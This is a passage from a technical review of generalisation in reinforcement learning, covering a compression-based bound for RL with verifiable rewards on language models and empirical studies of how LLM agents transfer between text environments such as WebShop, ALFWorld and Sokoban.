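A fourth guarantee does cover new tasks, and it works for networks with billions of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies it to language models that learn from rewards a program can check. Each prompt, such as a mathematics problem, corresponds to a level. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program then checks the result, for instance by running tests if the answer is code.

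A language model normally samples each token from its probabilities, so the distribution of answers changes with the weights. Zhu and colleagues use reparameterisation to draw the randomness from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the weights. Before the answer begins, the program draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution for every possible token at every step. At each step it divides the model's scores by the sampling temperature, adds that step's random numbers, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token has exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but the whole answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights.

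The next step is a union bound with unequal shares. Instead of dividing the allowed failure probability equally among all possible weight updates, Zhu and colleagues give larger shares to updates with short descriptions. An update that compresses to C bits gets a share of roughly 2^(−C). With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward on new prompts is then at least the average training reward minus

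Δ(1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ),

where m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled for each and Δ is the width of the range of rewards. The term 2 ln C pays for marking where the description ends. Simply counting all networks with IMPALA-CNN's weights, as in the earlier example from classification, amounts to setting C to about 20 million.

The penalty depends on the final update, not on how training found it, so the researchers could search with a large update and incur the penalty only for a small one. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, and used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, a version of the model with a fairly large set of extra weights. They then trained a student by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher supplies a training signal for every token.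 Training could change only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the student's network, or 3,984 in total. After training, the researchers rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result to less than a kilobyte. They tried ten different numbers of rounding values and added 4 bits to C to account for choosing the best.

The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. Training the small update by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

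The table shows the size of the update in each of four subjects. The penalties are calculated from the published sizes at 95 per cent confidence. They include 2.2 points because the researchers measured training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 answers to each, instead of the full set.

| Subject | Training prompts | Size of update, bits | Penalty, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
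| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points higher than the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points lower than the compressed student's. The original model got only about 5 per cent of the database queries right. That task has a strict answer format, so some of the improvement on it may come from learning the format.

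A held-out test would provide a better certificate. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound without the compression terms for a model chosen without looking at the test prompts. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, the error is about 2.4 points. The same test could certify the teacher directly, which would avoid giving up accuracy to get a smaller update.

The compression bound explains more, however. The update contains about one bit for every 59 mathematics problems in the training set, so it cannot be a list of memorised answers. The bound can also distinguish between two agents with the same network. In the maze experiments with random rewards, an agent that scored well had to store something about every maze, which no short description could contain, whereas a general rule for normal rewards might need far fewer bits.

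The guarantee applies to new prompts from the same collection but doesn't cover how well trained language models do on other tasks. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown such strong compression for much larger models without a loss of accuracy.

### The same penalty with 200 levels

The language-model result depends on having hundreds of thousands of prompts. Suppose an update compresses to 5,000 bits, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the experimenter samples 64 answers per prompt. At 95 per cent confidence, the penalty is about 0.07 with 456,285 prompts. With 200 levels and 64 episodes on each, the penalty is about 3.3, which exceeds the full range of rewards and makes the bound vacuous.

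More episodes on the same levels would hardly help. They reduce the factor 1 + 1/√n from 1.125 towards 1, so the penalty can't fall below about 2.95. For a penalty of 0.3 with 200 levels, even without sampling noise, the update would have to fit into about 36 bits, which is little more than one 32-bit weight.

A generator can supply more levels, and 5,000 bits would give a penalty of 0.3 with about 19,400 levels. At 10,000 levels, where the gap had closed in most Procgen games, the penalty would still be 0.42. Compressing the update may be harder than supplying the levels. Qwen3.5-4B could already read and write text before reinforcement learning began, so a small update was enough to improve it. A Procgen agent usually starts from random weights, so its update has to contain everything it learns about the game.

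### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Independent samples | Fixed before seeing them | What increases the penalty | Covers new levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Test levels | The policy | Fewer test levels | Yes |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Training levels | A distribution over policies | A larger move away from that distribution | Yes |
| Zitouni and colleagues | Episodes in one environment | A distribution over policies | A larger move, or slower mixing | No |
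| Zhu and colleagues | Training prompts | A code for describing updates | A longer description | Yes, as new prompts |

The Lipschitz-based bounds used smoothness to limit how many meaningfully different policies a network could represent. These four guarantees limit the choice of policy in other ways. A held-out test evaluates a single policy, the PAC-Bayes bounds loosen with distance from a prior, and the compression bound loosens with each bit needed to describe the policy.

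They also avoid the factor ν, which multiplied a difference between two states at every step. When a whole episode is one sample, the proof requires only that its return lie within fixed limits, and the measured return already includes any damage from compounding errors. An answer in the language-model experiments could be 4,096 tokens long, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. Over that many steps, the earlier recursion with ν = 1.05 would let a small difference grow by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁷, but the length of the answer does not appear in the compression penalty.

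The bound for individual steps does depend on the dynamics through the mixing time, which concerns probabilities rather than distances between states. Two episodes that begin almost identically can soon look completely different, which makes a Lipschitz bound useless, but the chain may still mix quickly if both end up with the same distribution of states.

All four guarantees concern the return a policy will earn, and none shows how close that is to the best possible return. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys a separate body of theory that does. In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best after roughly SAH³/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a grid of 25 cells with 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, that is about 800,000 episodes.

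These results also hold without a smooth policy, but they require the agent to explore the environment or have data that cover it. According to Steier, if a fixed dataset misses states that the target policy visits, no amount of such data guarantees improvement without further assumptions. A new Procgen level consists largely of states the agent has never visited, so a guarantee of near-optimal play there would also need an assumption about how the new states relate to the old ones.

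## The gap in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a Procgen agent, a language-model agent starts reinforcement learning with a network trained on a vast amount of text. The network may already encode what a fridge is for, or how online shops arrange their products. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it in a few environments, sometimes only one. Each observation is text, such as a description of a room or a list of search results. The agent usually writes some reasoning and then an action, such as "open fridge".

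For such an agent, a test can be new in several ways:

- A new task in a known environment, such as a different product to buy in the same simulated shop, is the closest counterpart to a held-out level.
- A new environment has other observations, actions and rules, such as a household instead of a shop.
- A new domain, such as law instead of mathematics, also requires different knowledge and perhaps a different kind of reasoning.

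*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates tasks from environments in much the same way, with a new task changing the objective and a new environment changing the interaction. Only tests on new tasks from the training source measure the generalisation gap as defined here, while the other tests measure out-of-distribution error.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

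In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights in one text environment at a time. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at each task and makes the model more likely to repeat those that scored above the group's average. The five environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

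The table gives the 7B model's average score out of 100, from eight attempts at each test task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
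| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

In the environment used for training, the 7B model gained 41.5 points on average, with a range of 14.9 to 65.4, and the 3B model gained 50.7 on average. In unseen environments, they gained an average of only 3.44 and 3.32 points respectively. The large gains were measured on test tasks, so the models learned something that worked on new tasks within the training environment. The published tables contain no scores on training tasks, so the ordinary generalisation gap, between training and test tasks, is unknown.

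The results behind the average of 3.44 vary widely between test environments. After training elsewhere, the 7B model gained 10.6 points on BabyAI but lost 0.1 on SearchQA and 1.4 on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld is hard to transfer to because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives the agent no information about what to correct.

The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In the example Xi and colleagues examined, the original model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products. After training with a search engine, the model searched for the key details instead.

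Training in one environment lowered the score in another in 5 of the 20 pairs for the 7B model and in 7 of 20 for the 3B model, although several of these losses were under two points and the tables don't report variation between training runs. The largest loss came after training in BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model learned to depend on the list. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

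Transfer between easy and hard tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the original 7B model solved them. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached when trained on hard tasks. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones gave the best overall score in five of the ten model-environment combinations, so the benefit of a curriculum was inconsistent.

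They also trained the 7B model in a second environment after the first. Across all 20 ordered pairs of environments, the score in the first fell by only 2.0 points on average, and by 9.3 at most. Scores in environments outside the pair could fall by more. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

### Sokoban and the household simulator

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which training environments do the least damage to skills elsewhere. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's but are harder, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid.

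The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues first gave it a supervised warm-up, training it to imitate expert solutions from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the warmed-up model's success rates, in per cent and averaged over three runs, before reinforcement learning and after 150 steps of it (300 in one row).

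| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban, 300 steps | 17.5 | 36.9 | 82.5 | 9.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

After reinforcement learning, the agents scored below the warmed-up model in every unseen environment. So when Liu and colleagues report that training on Sokoban generalises better to SciWorld than training on ALFWorld, they mean that it lowered performance less. Success in SciWorld fell from 18.0 per cent to 13.0 after training on Sokoban and to 10.0 after training on ALFWorld. The smaller drop after Sokoban is still surprising, because Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a realistic household.

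The proposed explanation is based on two properties of the training environment. State information richness is the amount of text the agent must process at each step, measured in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, with failures counted as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per state | Average attempt, steps |
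|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban combine long states with long attempts, and they ranked first and second for preserving skills elsewhere. WebShop has long states but short attempts, and ALFWorld has short states. This pattern fits the explanation, but four environments are few for testing two properties, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The measure of planning also depends heavily on how often the model fails. If the warmed-up model succeeded as often in these samples as in the tests, its successful Sokoban attempts took only about 7 steps, compared with about 14 in ALFWorld. Sokoban would then count as more complex than ALFWorld because the model usually failed at it.

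Another possibility is that Sokoban training did less damage because the model had learned less from it. Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the Sokoban training, which raised success in Sokoban to 82.5 per cent, the same rate that ALFWorld training had reached in ALFWorld. Sokoban training still ranked ahead of ALFWorld training overall, mainly because it preserved more skill in WebShop (36.9 against 30.5), but it no longer had an advantage in SciWorld (9.7 against 10.0).

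The two studies differ on whether training in one environment raises or lowers scores in others. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 5.7 points higher on WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' model scored 7.8 points lower. The studies used different models, scoring methods and starting points. The Qwen models had no preparation in these environments, so some of their gains may come from learning how to act over several turns, which the Llama model had already learned in its warm-up, though neither study tests this.

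### Irrelevant text, warm-up and written reasoning

Changing how much planning a task requires usually means changing the task, so Liu and colleagues varied richness instead. They added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. The text might give an ALFWorld room a blue wall, or a monitor showing a page from WebShop. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

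The extra text helped most after WebShop training, raising success in ALFWorld from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent, above the warmed-up model's 21.9 per cent. A repeat of the experiment used a second starting model, which had no supervised warm-up and only 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Across both starting models, the extra text raised 11 of the 15 scores in unseen environments, lowered 3 and left 1 unchanged.

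Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence for richness. However, the added text also varied at random, so it may have taught the model to ignore irrelevant details, as the coloured rectangles did in CoinRun. Adding a fixed passage of the same length instead would help to separate the two explanations.

The supervised warm-up reduced later drops in success in the environments it covered, but led to a larger drop in Sokoban, which it did not cover. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent with the warm-up and from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without it. After WebShop training, Sokoban success fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent with the warm-up but hardly changed without it (12.5 to 12.8). The ALFWorld and WebShop examples in the warm-up included failed attempts, so familiarity with an environment may be enough to provide some protection.

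Written reasoning made the largest difference. When Liu and colleagues turned it off during both training and testing, the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5. Training in Sokoban without reasoning raised success in Sokoban from 49.8 to 74.8 per cent but cut success in ALFWorld from 20.0 to 9.2. In a few other cases, mostly tests on Sokoban, models without reasoning also did better. A model that goes straight from observation to action can apparently learn shortcuts that work well in one environment but not in others.

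### New rules and new subjects

Two papers from 2025 appear to contradict each other about how far reinforcement learning generalises. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used equal computing power.

In one task, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows instructions to navigate a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed only the pictures.

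| Change in the test | Start, % | After reinforcement learning, % | After SFT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Names of directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Names of directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Cities other than New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

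The two rows for directions give the accuracy of individual steps. Reinforcement learning improved every score, and SFT lowered them all. The prompt states which rule applies, so one policy could be optimal under both rules, as the principle of unchanged optimality requires. But the rule never varied during training, so a model could score well there without using the stated rule.

The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how many times the model could have its answer checked. After each answer to the card problem, a program told the model whether it was right, and the model could try again. With up to ten checks, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points, but with one check the gain was 0.48. A model that had already had too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after reinforcement learning.

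In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between subjects by comparing 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training subjects, three of them by more than 23 points, while one improved by 24. Eight models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so their results provide little evidence about whether gains in training subjects carry over to others.

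In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained one small model separately on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or other subjects. None of the three versions improved significantly overall on problems outside its own category. Mathematics training helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with law, finance or medicine. The result also depends on the starting model, since a different one, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 1.41 points outside mathematics after mathematics training.

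The findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning can generalise better than SFT and still leave a model worse at law than it was before. The tests also differed. Chu and colleagues changed one feature of a task, kept the skill it required, and had agents act over several turns with feedback, whereas Hu and colleagues changed the subject area and used benchmarks of separate questions. The advantage over SFT may partly reflect the choice of training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to make SFT generalise as well by filtering its training data.

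### Scores as the number of environments grows

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide the nearest counterpart to the CoinRun curve. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task, one at a time. If p is the success rate on a held-out test, they define the loss as L = −ln p and fit

L = K D^(−α) + L_∞,

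where D is the quantity that varies, K is a constant and L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A larger α means that adding data helps more.

They also distinguish new worlds from new structures. A world is a particular code repository, app or website. A structure is a way of interacting with it, including the available tools and what each action does.

| What increases | α | Reduction in L − L_∞ per doubling |
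|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Seeds or starting states only | 0.07 | 5% |

In a direct test with software repositories, He and colleagues fixed the number of environments at 64. Replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0 to 26.1 per cent. Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments.

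New seeds closed the gap in CoinRun but did very little here. This is probably because CoinRun's test levels differ from its training levels only in their seeds, while an unseen repository also differs from the training repositories in other ways. Variety in training seems to help most when it matches the variety in the test.

He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not that their exact values are. Their curves measure different kinds of generalisation. The tests on software and apps used unseen worlds, while the web tests used new tasks on familiar sites. The mathematics and programming experiments had only one world, so their exponent of 0.41 for environments describes generalisation to new structures. There are no matching curves for training scores, so it is unclear how the gap itself changes.

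Other experiments suggest that gains become smaller or less regular as environments are added. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 and raised the average score on four tool-use tests from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, with diminishing gains after 500 environments.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding training environments did not steadily improve agents that receive images. With a fixed computing budget, training a 4B model in all 200 environments raised its score on unseen single-turn tasks from 13.8 to 17.6 but lowered its score on unseen multi-turn tasks from 9.5 to 8.3. Training in 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities without pulling the weights in opposite directions, gave scores of 21.0 on single-turn tasks and 12.2 on multi-turn tasks. Thirty environments chosen largely at random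 gave 17.9 and 7.1, so the benefit came from how the environments were chosen.

Interference was much weaker when the same environments used text. Training one model on the mixture, rather than a separate model for each environment, lowered the average score by 1.3 per cent with text and 10.7 per cent with images. The fixed budget may also matter. Each environment gets less training when there are 200 of them, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had too little.

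Environments can also vary in ways that their number doesn't capture. *CompoWorld* (2026) combined several environments into larger ones. With the number of environments held equal and 1,000 example episodes for each version, combining them raised the score on one automation benchmark from 12.8 to 33.3. That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may differ under reinforcement learning. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the harness, the software that connects a model to its environment, which most training keeps fixed.

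### Game-level lessons and the problem of pretraining

Some lessons from games also apply to language-model agents. A score in a new environment needs a baseline, and the model's score before reinforcement learning can replace the random policy's score used in games. Without that baseline, a score of 13.0 per cent in SciWorld after training on Sokoban would look like successful transfer instead of a loss. Irrelevant variation in the observations also seems to help generalisation in both settings, as does training that includes mistakes and second attempts.

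The effect of the action rule is still untested. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 in training and 0.4 in testing, and the lower temperature favours the most probable words more strongly. In Miner, switching from sampling to greedy play alone reduced a competent policy to chance, but none of these studies reports how much its results depend on the temperature. They also do not test whether norms, margins or the information a network stores about its training tasks can predict the gap in language-model agents.

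Pretraining may have exposed language-model agents to the test environments, a problem that does not arise with Procgen. BabyAI came out in 2018, ALFWorld in 2020 and WebShop in 2022, so the pretraining text may have included their descriptions, code or even solutions. "Unseen" therefore means only that reinforcement learning did not use the environment. Subtracting the starting model's score removes the effect of knowledge it could already use, but reinforcement learning may also make the model better at using something it had memorised. A held-out certificate requires that the test tasks had no influence on the policy, which is hard to establish for a public benchmark.

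Testing agents in newly generated worlds partly solves this problem. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents to answer questions about a fictional universe, then tests them on newly generated universes whose facts cannot have appeared in any earlier text. Scores followed a similar pattern in the training universe, a new one of the same size and a new one ten times larger, so the agents had not simply memorised the facts. This is close to testing on a new seed in Procgen, although the question format and search tool stay the same.
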